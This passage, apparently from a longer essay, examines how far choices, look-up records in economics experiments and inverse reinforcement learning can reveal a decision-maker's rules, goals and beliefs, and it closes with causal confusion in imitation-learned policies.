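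Their network predicted a player's next choice from the previous four choices and the points each had earned, and was correct 72.3% of the time. A standard learning model, which estimates each door's value from past points and favours the best, was correct 68.2% of the time. A second network that received only the choices was correct 69.9% of the time. It had learned to continue patterns, such as choosing the same door again.

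These figures don't show when the full network relied on points and when it relied on patterns, because both often lead to the same choice. Fintz and colleagues therefore made up sequences for which the two simpler models made different predictions. The table gives each model's probability that the next choice would be door 1.

| Last four doors | Points earned | Learning model | Choices-only network | Full network |
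|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The full network continued the pattern when the points were steady but, like the learning model, abandoned door 1 when they fell. Only the points differ between the first two rows, so this intervention shows that they can change the network's choice. Fintz and colleagues infer that people also mix the two strategies and rely more on patterns when no door is clearly best.

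That inference is less certain than the description of the network. The sequences did not occur in the data, so there were no human choices to compare with the network's predictions. The network also learned from everyone together, so it could have acquired both tendencies from a population in which some people mostly followed the points and others mostly followed patterns, as the policy trained on a mixed crowd in game B did.

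### When a network learns the dataset

All these inferences depend on the network having learned something about people in general, but it might have learned something peculiar to one dataset. For instance, the preference for the upper left corner in four-in-a-row might come partly from how people use a phone screen.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this worry on choices between gambles. One of their datasets came from laboratory experiments with 446 participants and 150 pairs of gambles. Another, choices13k, contained over 13,000 pairs and came from online workers. Earlier researchers had reported that a network trained on choices13k outperformed every theory proposed by humans.

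Thomas and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Each network predicted the share of people who would choose a given gamble. The network trained only on laboratory choices had a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory gambles and 17 on online ones. The network trained only on online choices had a typical error of 11 points on new online gambles and 14 on laboratory ones. The online dataset was much larger, but training on it did not produce a more general theory. Simpler machine-learning models also did worse on the dataset they were not trained on.

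The laboratory and online groups differed most when one gamble dominated the other. A gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. The share of people who chose the dominant gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

This suggested a reply to the worry. The online participants might have been weighing the gambles in much the same way as the laboratory participants, only less reliably. Thomas and colleagues adjusted the laboratory network's predictions using two numbers fitted to the online data. They treated 27.6% of the online participants as guessing, and moved the predicted probabilities for everyone else closer to even by multiplying the log-odds by 0.62. For example, if the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the adjusted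 prediction is about 76%. The typical error on new online gambles fell from 17 points to 12, close to that of the network trained on online choices.

So noise could account for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets, and a defender of the argument from constraint can say that both networks had learned something about a shared way of choosing. But the researchers needed a second dataset to find the problem and existing theory about dominance to interpret it. An automatic method for explaining the networks' predictions did not straightforwardly recover the relevant features.

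The noise also has more than one possible mechanism. The datasets record only the share of participants who chose each gamble, and that share is the same on average whether 27.6% of people always guess or everyone guesses 27.6% of the time.

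## The view that reasons are inner causes, and what players look at

On the third view, a program could choose as a player does in every possible situation and still not share the player's reasons. The best-known argument for separating behaviour from inner process this way is about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation about anything but, he argued, had no intelligence.

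### A machine that looks up every reply

The conversation is typed and lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose programmers list every conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

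The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. But he thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do and their minds worked on different principles. In this argument he rules out one kind of process but does not say which kind intelligence requires.

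He also describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. His moves match a grandmaster's perfectly, but he moves his knight only because a grandmaster has just moved a knight on the other board.

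Nobody could build the conversation machine. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable. He is arguing against the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what something is.

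Dennett pressed the objection differently, proposing that the definition also require an intelligent system to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that Dennett was conceding his point, because the new condition concerns the inner process. The condition may also exclude people, whose own methods might only postpone the exponential growth long enough to respond sensibly. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

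The objection about size works better as a point about evidence. A chess program that matches people in far more positions than it could store must be doing something other than looking moves up, as holders of the cautious view would expect. But a table is practical for small games. A game with two options a side has eight payoffs. If each is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 10⁸ such games, and a table of the prediction rule's choice in every one would take about 12 megabytes. In all of these games, the table would give the same choice as a player who follows the prediction rule.

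The table would also pass a test in which we change the payoffs, since it switches from Top to Bottom between game A and game B just as the player does. In that sense the column player's payoffs are a reason for both. But the player has another reason, the expectation that the opponent will choose Right, and the table contains no such expectation. We could change the player's expectation without changing the payoffs, for instance by saying that the opponent will toss a coin. The player should then switch to Top, which has the better average payoff.

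### Pylyshyn's tests

Pylyshyn's tests for strong equivalence are ways to find out about such intermediate steps. The most direct test is to look for traces of them, for example by asking people to think aloud and comparing the partial results they report with the program's.

Another method is to compare how hard different problems are. If one problem takes a program twice as many steps as another, people who use the same procedure should usually find it harder or take longer over it. Mistakes are also evidence. A player who follows the prediction rule will sometimes go wrong by misreading the opponent's payoffs, but a player who follows the averaging rule can't make that mistake, because the rule doesn't use those payoffs.

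Pylyshyn's remaining test is whether behaviour changes sensibly with what people believe and want. He used it mainly to separate procedures from the basic operations that make up the mind's architecture. A basic operation should work the same way whatever a person believes, so if new information changes how someone does a task, the task must involve more than basic operations. Telling a player about the coin toss is such a test.

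These tests can count against a proposed procedure more easily than establish one, because different procedures may take similar times and produce similar mistakes. Van Opheusden and colleagues used two of these tests when they checked their four-in-a-row model against players' thinking times and eye movements.

Quine would still ask what observation could favour one of two rules that fit a person's choices equally well. Some economists have found such an observation by hiding a game's payoffs and recording which ones a player uncovers.

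### Bargaining over hidden amounts

Camerer, Johnson and colleagues first tried this in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993). Two players bargain over a sum of money, which experimenters call a pie. The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses it, the pie shrinks and the second player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses that, the pie shrinks again and the first player makes the last proposal. The pie was worth about $5.00 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third, with small changes from game to game.

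Game theory solves this game by backward induction, which starts at the end:

- In the third round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, because the second player's only alternative is nothing.
- In the second round, the second player must therefore offer the first player $1.25, and keeps the other $1.25.
- In the first round, the first player must therefore offer the second player $1.25, and keeps $3.75.

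The result is an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by acting differently. The first offer equals the second pie minus the third, so a player needs both figures to work it out. If the third pie were $0.75, the equilibrium offer would be $1.75.

A program called MouseLab hid each pie in a box on the screen. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the program recorded each look. Crawford (2006) reports in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* that 10% of the players in the baseline condition never opened the third-round pie and 19% never opened the second. If such players had made the equilibrium offer, they could not have done so for the reasons the theory assumes. Crawford adds that "in a non-magical world" nobody should expect them to keep making the right offer in new games.

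These players tended to make choices far from the equilibrium, so their choices alone would not have misled anyone. The other players didn't bargain as the theory predicts either. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, report an average offer of $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium offer of $1.25. Players spent 60 to 75% of their looking time on the first pie and only 5 to 10% on the third, and they mostly looked through the rounds in forward order. Those who looked more often at the later pies made offers slightly closer to the equilibrium, but the relationship was weak.

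Players who make generous offers may not have done the backward induction, or they may have done it and then offered more out of fairness or for fear that the other player would reject a low offer. To separate these explanations, Johnson and colleagues had people bargain with a computer, which they described as a rational player interested only in its own money. The average offer fell to $1.84. They then taught the same people backward induction, without telling them which boxes to open. The average offer fell to $1.22, and the players now looked at the pies in roughly the order that backward induction requires, starting with the last.

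About 30% of the fall from $2.11 to $1.22 therefore came with the change of opponent and 70% with the training. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited calculation explains most of the departure from equilibrium and fairness explains some. But playing a computer known to be rational also removes doubt about how the opponent will respond, so the 30% doesn't measure fairness alone. In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) also paired trained players with untrained ones, and offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

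### From look-ups to rules

With three pies, a player's search can vary mainly in one way, forwards or backwards. A game in a table of payoffs allows many more patterns. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, used 18 such games, in which each player had between two and four options. One of them has the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

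| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 75, 51 | 42, 27 |
| Bottom | 48, 80 | 89, 68 |

A row player who follows the averaging rule chooses Bottom, which averages 68.5 against 58.5 for Top. The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so a row player who follows the prediction rule expects Left and chooses Top. A third rule is to aim for the highest single payoff, which is the 89 in Bottom.

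Costa-Gomes and colleagues needed two assumptions to connect these rules with the boxes. They call the first Occurrence: if a rule needs a payoff, a player who follows the rule must open that payoff's box at least once. The other assumption, Adjacency, is that players open boxes one straight after the other when they need to compare or combine their contents. In this game, the two assumptions imply:

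| Rule | Choice | Boxes the player must open | Boxes the player must open in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Bottom | All four of their own | 75 and 42, and 48 and 89; or 75 and 48, and 42 and 89 |
| Highest payoff | Bottom | Their own 75, 42 and 89 | None |
| Prediction | Top | All four of the opponent's, and their own 75 and 48 | The opponent's in pairs, by row or by column; and 75 and 48 |

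A player aiming for the highest payoff can ignore the 48, because the 89 in the same row already beats both payoffs in the other row. Under the same assumptions, look-ups can't distinguish players who compare totals from players who compare averages, because both need the same boxes in the same pairs. Look-ups do show which considerations a player took in and which ones the player combined, and that is most of what we want to know when we ask about a player's reasons.

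Occurrence is hard to dispute but often too weak to be useful, because anyone who opens enough boxes will satisfy it by chance. Adjacency is more informative but less certain. To check both, Costa-Gomes and colleagues taught a separate group how to find the equilibrium in such games, but not how to search, and paid them for finding it. These players opened every box the equilibrium rule needs in 98% of cases, a case being one player in one game. They opened them in the necessary pairs in 94% of the cases in which they chose correctly, but in only 47% of the cases in which they didn't. Adjacency therefore seems to be evidence of how the trained players calculated.

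The researchers also checked whether hiding the payoffs changed how people played. Another group played with all the boxes permanently open, and their choices did not differ significantly from those made with the payoffs hidden.

### How look-ups changed the classification

In easy games, where one option was better whatever the opponent did, the untrained players chose it more than 80% of the time. In the three-option games that take three rounds of such reasoning to solve, they made the equilibrium choice only 11% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained players. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Slips in an equilibrium calculation would not usually push accuracy below that, so the errors suggest that most players were following other rules. The averaging and prediction rules both lead to the equilibrium choice in the easiest games and to a different choice in the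 three-round games.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues then asked which of nine rules each of the 45 untrained players was following. One of the rules, the deletion rule, resembles the prediction rule. A player who follows it crosses out any option that the opponent would be foolish to choose, then averages over the rest. In the game above, this player crosses out Right and chooses Top, as a player following the prediction rule does. The two rules lead to the same choice in nearly all of the 18 games, and the averaging and highest-payoff rules lead to the same choice as each other in all 18.

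They estimated how common each rule was in three ways. One method used only choices. A cautious method could give a choice less weight as evidence for a rule if the player had not opened the boxes needed to apply that rule. The full method also favoured whichever rule best explained which boxes a player had opened.

| Rule | Choices only | Look-ups, cautious method | Look-ups, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
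| Averaging | 24%, together with highest payoff | 23% | 45% |
| Highest payoff | Not separable from averaging | 0% | 2% |
| Prediction | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Deletion | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| All others | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The classification of individual players changed more than these shares show. The researchers could assign 38 of the 45 players to one rule with a probability of at least 90% using choices alone, and 43 using the full method. Eleven players' choices fitted the averaging and highest-payoff rules equally well, and their look-ups pointed to averaging for ten and highest payoff for one. Another 16 players moved to a different rule. Ten of these moved to the averaging rule, including six whose choices had looked more like the prediction rule.

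The ten averaging players are the closest thing here to an answer to Quine. Two rules fitted their choices equally well in all 18 games, but their look-ups favoured one of the rules. Unlike Quine's grammars, however, these rules would give different choices in some games, such as one where the option with the highest single payoff had the lower average. The experiment left out such games, so the look-ups supplied evidence that choices in them could have provided.

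The reclassification appears only with the full method, which relies on stronger assumptions about how people search. The cautious method separates the averaging rule from the highest-payoff rule but otherwise changes the classification little. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore estimate that the averaging and prediction rules together account for between 65% and 90% of players, and the deletion rule for between 0 and 20%, depending on how much one trusts the model of search.

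### Guessing games

Later experiments gave clearer evidence about the deletion rule. In *Studying Cognition via Information Search in Two-Person Guessing Game Experiments* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2007), two players each guess a number. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and the computer moves any guess outside the limits to the nearest limit. Players earn more the closer their guess is to their own target multiplied by the other player's guess.

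Suppose Anna's limits are 300 and 900 and her target is 1.3, while Ben's limits are 300 and 500 and his target is 1.5. If Anna follows the averaging rule, she treats every guess within Ben's limits as equally likely. Their midpoint is 400, so she guesses 1.3 × 400 = 520. If she follows the prediction rule, she works out what Ben would guess if he applied the averaging rule to her. The midpoint of her limits is 600, so he would aim for 1.5 × 600 = 900, but his upper limit reduces this to 500. Anna therefore guesses 1.3 × 500 = 650.

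The players could choose among hundreds of numbers, so they were very unlikely to hit a rule's exact guess repeatedly by chance. Of 88 players, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least seven of the 16 games. Twenty followed the averaging rule and twelve the prediction rule. Three went a step further and replied to an opponent who uses the prediction rule, and the other eight appeared to play the equilibrium. The deletion rule usually gives a different guess from the prediction rule in these games, and the researchers found no significant number of players following it.

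That result supports the conclusion reached with the full method from look-ups in the earlier experiment, although the people and the games were different. Results from trained players support it too. Costa-Gomes and Crawford taught some people the deletion rule and paid them to use it. Seven of the 19 who passed a test on it drifted into the prediction rule when they played, which cost them money. People trained in the prediction rule made their rule's exact guess 91% of the time, compared with 62% for those trained in the deletion rule. These differences in difficulty are the kind of evidence Pylyshyn recommended.

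The six numbers in each game were hidden in boxes, and some players opened the boxes in almost the order of a written calculation. In each of the first three games, one untrained player began by opening the boxes for their own lower and upper limits, then the partner's target, the partner's two limits and their own target. This is the order of the prediction rule's steps in Anna's calculation. The same player gave the prediction rule's exact guess in 13 of the 16 games.

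Another player gave the prediction rule's exact guess in all 16 games, which is the strongest evidence for a rule that choices alone can provide. But in each of the first five games, this player did not open at least one of the partner's limits. The rule uses those limits to work out whether the partner's guess will change. In Anna's position, someone who ignored Ben's upper limit would expect him to guess 900 and would guess much higher than 650. The player's guesses in those five games matched the rule only because the unopened limits happened not to matter. From the sixth game on, the player opened almost all the boxes the rule needs.

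Here the player's choices matched the rule perfectly, though the player lacked some of the rule's reasons. The bargaining data showed only that this was possible. The difference is small, since the player still seems to have thought about what the partner would do. But it would lead to a wrong prediction in a game where the missing limit mattered, and the look-ups revealed this before any choice did.

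The eight apparent equilibrium players are the reverse case, because their choices revealed a difference that their look-ups had not yet explained. They gave the exact equilibrium guess 86% of the time when both targets were above 1 or both below, but only 22% of the time when one was above and one below. The usual ways of finding an equilibrium work equally well in both kinds of game, and people trained in them did equally well in both as a group. The eight players must have been using some rule that resembles the equilibrium only in certain games. In 2007, Costa-Gomes and Crawford still did not know what the rule was, and hoped to find out from a finer analysis of the look-ups.

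### Memorising first

The main weakness of the method is that a player could open all the boxes in any order, memorise what is in them and only then start to think. Crawford accepts that researchers could then infer nothing about the player's reasoning from the order of the look-ups. An imitation network that receives every payoff at once poses a similar problem, because it has no look-ups to record.

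Memorising is a much bigger problem for Adjacency than for Occurrence. A player who never opened a box can't have memorised its contents, so an unopened box is still evidence that the player lacked that information. But an opened box is weak evidence that the player used what was in it, because people open many boxes out of curiosity. It is therefore safer to use look-ups to rule out a reason than to establish one.

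Crawford defends Adjacency by arguing that opening a box takes almost no effort, while keeping numbers in mind does. In Anna's averaging calculation, 1.3 × (300 + 500)/2, if she adds the limits first, she never has to hold more than two numbers at once: the two limits, then their sum, then the sum and her target. If she multiplies each limit by her target separately, at one point she has to hold three. A player who wants to save effort will therefore open Ben's two limits one after the other, add them and forget them.

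People mostly behaved as this argument predicts. They were not allowed to write anything down, and they kept reopening the same boxes, which would have been unnecessary if they had memorised the contents. Memorising is also much harder with the 8 to 16 payoffs of the matrix games than with three pies. But the argument describes what is efficient for most people, and one player in the guessing games was an exception. This player gave the averaging rule's exact guess nine times, yet in nine of the 16 games never opened the partner's two limits in succession. Instead, they repeatedly opened one limit, then their own target, then the other limit. Costa-Gomes and Crawford think the player was averaging and was comfortable holding three numbers in mind. Their statistical procedure, which assumed Adjacency, classified this player as following the deletion rule.

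### Crawford's answer to Gul and Pesendorfer

Gul and Pesendorfer had argued that economic theories are about choices, so that only choices can test them. Crawford points out that opening a box is itself a deliberate act, unlike activity in a brain region. Economists can therefore explain a player's search as they would any other choice, by its costs and benefits, and the argument about memory does exactly that. (He also notes an advantage of brain scans, which might still pick up something from a player who memorises first.)

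This reply makes look-ups more acceptable to economists, but it also limits how much they can support the third view. If opening a box is behaviour, a larger table could list which box to open next, given everything the player has seen so far. A program could then copy a player's look-ups and choices without calculating anything. Look-ups are good evidence about people because we already have reason to believe that people calculate, and the open question is what information they use.

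Crawford's main argument is about prediction. In the guessing games, most players whose rule he could identify departed from equilibrium because they had too simple an idea of what their partner would do. An economist who had only their choices and the standard theory would have to assume they were in equilibrium and explain their guesses by unusual preferences, such as altruism or spite. In a new game, the same simple ideas would lead to different departures from equilibrium, so the economist's predictions would probably fail.

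That is a strong argument against assuming equilibrium, but a weaker one for recording look-ups, since the guesses alone had identified the rules of nearly half the players. Crawford concedes that with an unlimited capacity for experiments, researchers might learn all they need to know about behaviour from choices. But he argues that nobody has that capacity, and that in the experiments people can run, look-ups show the rules more clearly than choices alone do.

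## How far choices alone can fix the decision rule

Crawford's concession doesn't settle how much an experimenter who could choose the games would learn about a player's decision rule from the player's choices. When there are only two candidate rules, we can work this out with a short calculation.

### The odds between two rules

Suppose a researcher thinks that a row player is equally likely to follow the averaging rule or the prediction rule, so that the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a player with either rule picks the wrong option by mistake 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the researcher should multiply the odds in favour of the prediction rule, after each choice, by

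probability of that choice under the prediction rule ÷ its probability under the averaging rule.

In game A both rules lead to Top. Under either rule, the player chooses Top with probability 0.9 and Bottom with probability 0.1, so neither choice changes the researcher's odds between the rules. The odds stay at 1 to 1 even after a thousand A games.

In game B the prediction rule leads to Bottom and the averaging rule to Top. Each choice of Bottom therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the prediction rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three in a row multiply them by 729, which takes a researcher who began at even odds to a probability of 99.9%. A researcher who began at 100 to 1 against the prediction rule would now favour it by about 7 to 1. Which situations are observed therefore matters more than the amount of data, and millions of choices don't help if they all come from situations like game A.

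The factor of 9 depends on the error rate. If players err 30% of the time, each choice of Bottom multiplies the odds by only 2.3, and three multiply them by about 13. The calculation also assumes that both rules are equally easy to follow, but the results from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's trained players suggest that this is not always true. If players following the prediction rule erred 20% of the time and those following the averaging rule erred 10% of the time, each choice of Top in game A would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The A games would then provide a little evidence, but only if the researcher already knew the error rates.

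A more serious limit is that the figure of 729 compares only two rules. A cautious player might choose the option whose worst payoff is highest. In both games that option is Bottom, which always gives at least 4, while Top can give 2. After three B games, a researcher who hadn't thought of this rule would probably be almost certain that the cautious player was predicting the opponent. An A game would help tell these two rules apart. But no number of A and B games can separate the prediction rule from the deletion rule, because they lead to the same choices in both games.

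Researchers can add a new game for each new rule they think of, as long as the rules sometimes lead to different choices, but they can't list every rule in advance. The eight apparent equilibrium players in the guessing games, for example, were following some rule that nobody had listed.

### Goals that fit the same choices

Both rules in this comparison assume that the player wants a high payoff. If the researcher also doubts that, many combinations of goal and decision rule could explain even the player's complete policy.

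Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a player's reward from behaviour. A reward assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the player wants it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In every situation, following the policy must be worth at least as much as departing from it once and then returning to it. A constant reward always passes this test, because it makes every option equally good. A row player who did not care about the payoffs could just as well play Top in game A and Bottom in game B. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the constant reward, but the preference comes from the researcher, not from the player's choices.

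Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less obvious example. In the model economists commonly use for imperfect choices, an option's probability rises exponentially with its value. If we set the reward for each option to the logarithm of the probability that the player chooses it, the model reproduces the policy exactly. Someone who picks Top 70% of the time gets a reward of log 0.7 for Top and log 0.3 for Bottom, and the model turns these back into 70% and 30%. With this reward, the future is worth zero from every situation, so a player who plans ahead and one who doesn't would behave identically. The reward fits the choices perfectly, but it only restates how likely the player is to make them.

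Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences in reward leave behaviour unchanged. One kind, potential shaping, adds a bonus when the player enters a situation and takes it back when the player leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for situation s, and γ is the factor by which the player discounts each further step, the reward R for moving from s to s′ becomes

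R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a chess player attaches a bonus of 10 to a position. Moving into it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving out one step later subtracts 10, which the player discounts to 9, so the two cancel. A player who enjoys the position for its own sake, and minds leaving it just as much, will choose the same moves as one who cares only about the result.

Another kind of change spreads a reward differently over the possible outcomes of an option while keeping its average the same. Suppose the column player tosses a coin to choose between Left and Right. Top pays 8 against Left and 2 against Right, an average of 5, so it beats Bottom, which pays 4. A row player who valued both outcomes of Top at 5 would also choose Top, and so would one who valued them at 20 and −10. If the column player then always plays Right, the player who wants the money switches to Bottom, because 4 is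 more than 2, while the player who values both outcomes at 5 stays with Top. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a new environment changes what an option leads to, then for any average value we choose, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the option that value in the new environment.

This result holds only if the reward can depend on what happens after the choice. A reward that can depend only on the situation and the option can't be spread over outcomes. But Rawat and Rust point out that potential shaping can still lead to different behaviour once the environment changes.

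Mistakes reduce the ambiguity. A player who always picks the best option shows only which one is best. If mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options widens, their frequency also shows how large the gap is. Skalse and colleagues prove that fewer rewards fit a player who errs this way than one who never errs. This somewhat supports the cautious view's emphasis on matching human errors. However, the proof assumes that errors follow an exact formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that people's errors do.

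The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy for the same environment, since any reward that shares its best policies with the true one will do. Other aims may require more evidence or more assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, observing the same player in two sufficiently different environments can fix the reward up to a constant, given a known discount rate and the usual formula for errors. Sometimes the goal is already clear. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers have used the directions of serves to estimate what servers *believe* about their chances.

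### Beliefs that fit the same choices

Beliefs can be as ambiguous as goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent always picks what it believes to be best, that we know its goal, and that it is right about the effects of its choices in the environment where we have watched it. They imagine a medical program that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the program might have. The success rates below follow from their equations:

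| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models make the same predictions for ordinary patients, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Their predictions for the new patients can still differ, because hidden differences between people affect both blood pressure and recovery. The program's behaviour with ordinary patients therefore doesn't show which treatment it would choose for the new ones.

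Watching an agent in more environments narrows the possibilities, and Bellot and colleagues show how to calculate how far. If we know that something will change but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any choice. That is an extreme case. In the step from game A to game B, for instance, the experimenter knows exactly which numbers have changed, but not how the player will interpret them.

### Splitting a policy into a goal and a way of planning

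These results all assume that the player chooses well or errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's skill, biases and oversights.

They then show that any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner could simply ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. The following pairs, adapted from their argument, all lead to Top in game A and Bottom in game B:

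| What the player wants | How the player plans |
|---|---|
| High payoffs | Predicts the opponent and makes the best reply |
| Nothing | Plays Top in A and Bottom in B, whatever the goal |
| To play Top in A and Bottom in B | Picks the option with the most immediate reward |
| To avoid playing Top in A and Bottom in B | Picks the option with the least immediate reward |
| Low payoffs | Predicts the opponent and makes the reply that serves this goal worst |

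Observing the player in more games doesn't help, because each pair can be extended to fit whatever the player does there.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward turns any pair that fits a policy into that policy, and this step adds little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three middle rows of the table need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it differs only by two minus signs.

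The sensible pair is probably more complex than the three in the middle, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it. Their result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program. They reply that such a language would be unreasonable, which is plausible, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

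A researcher who knows the whole policy can predict the player's choices without knowing which of the rival pairs is correct, because all the pairs imply the same choices. Accurate prediction might be enough for Friedman. But which pair is correct would matter to someone who wanted to help the player, since helping a person who wants high payoffs and helping one who wants low payoffs require opposite actions.

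Nor does the argument make every reason unknowable. In all five rows the column player's payoffs cause the change from Top to Bottom, so they are a reason for the choice whichever pair is right. What the choices leave open is what the player was trying to achieve. (Looking inside the player or the program may not settle this either, since several accounts can fit the same internal activity.)

### Assumptions about people

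People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about likely goals and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think a small set might be enough to infer the rest from data. Dennett's intentional stance already includes one such assumption, that the agent is rational.

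For the two-rule game, we can rule out every row of the table except the first if we make the modest assumption that people who earn money for their points want more points and mostly do what seems likely to get them. This assumption doesn't favour the prediction rule over the averaging rule, but the B games can.

Assumptions about human limits can help us infer more from a player's choices. Suppose someone loses the same kind of chess ending twenty times. Under a model that allows only random mistakes, the losses would tend to suggest that the player wanted to lose. A model that allows for short-sighted planning can explain the losses better. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work in which Evans and colleagues estimated people's preferences together with specific biases, including short-sightedness and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

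More recent methods make similar assumptions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) treats a few demonstrations as the work of a planner with limited abilities, and infers from them what the person was trying to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that attention takes effort, and estimates both what an agent wants and how much effort the agent needs to find things out.

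These methods restore much of the inference, but their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions. An economist who assumed that the players in the bargaining experiments were selfish would have attributed their generous offers entirely to poor calculation and missed the role of fairness. Johnson and colleagues also relied on choices to separate fairness from poor calculation, but they varied the suspected causes one at a time.

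### The right action from the wrong cue

Extra information can make an imitation policy worse, whereas in the cases so far extra data was at worst useless. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks match the recorded driving well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives the car itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

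The light comes on because the driver brakes, but in the recordings it predicts braking very well, since a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. When a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action, the mistake is now usually called causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this addition predicted held-out expert choices better than the network without it, but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation in which a policy given the car's recent path did better on held-out demonstrations than one that wasn't. When driving, the policy with the extra information covered just over half as much distance as the other and had about twice as many collisions, though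 the number of collisions varied widely.

Their remedy resembles the choice of B games. They trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, found the situations in which versions using different subsets disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. This needed far fewer questions than a standard method that asks the expert about the situations an imitator gets into. When no expert was available, they let the versions act and favoured the inputs that led to the highest scores. This is a good way to find a policy that works, but it gives weaker evidence about the expert's reasons, because the expert may have used different cues.

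De Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue on purpose. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied a version of the problem that arises without an added cue, when a policy that sees recent observations learns to repeat the previous action. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also reports similar confusion in rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot behaviour, even with many comparisons.

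Work from 2025 and 2026 has found the same fault in much larger robot policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the image was usually enough to identify the task, so a policy could do well without following instructions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how policies that have learned such shortcuts follow the old visual cues and fail when the scene changes.

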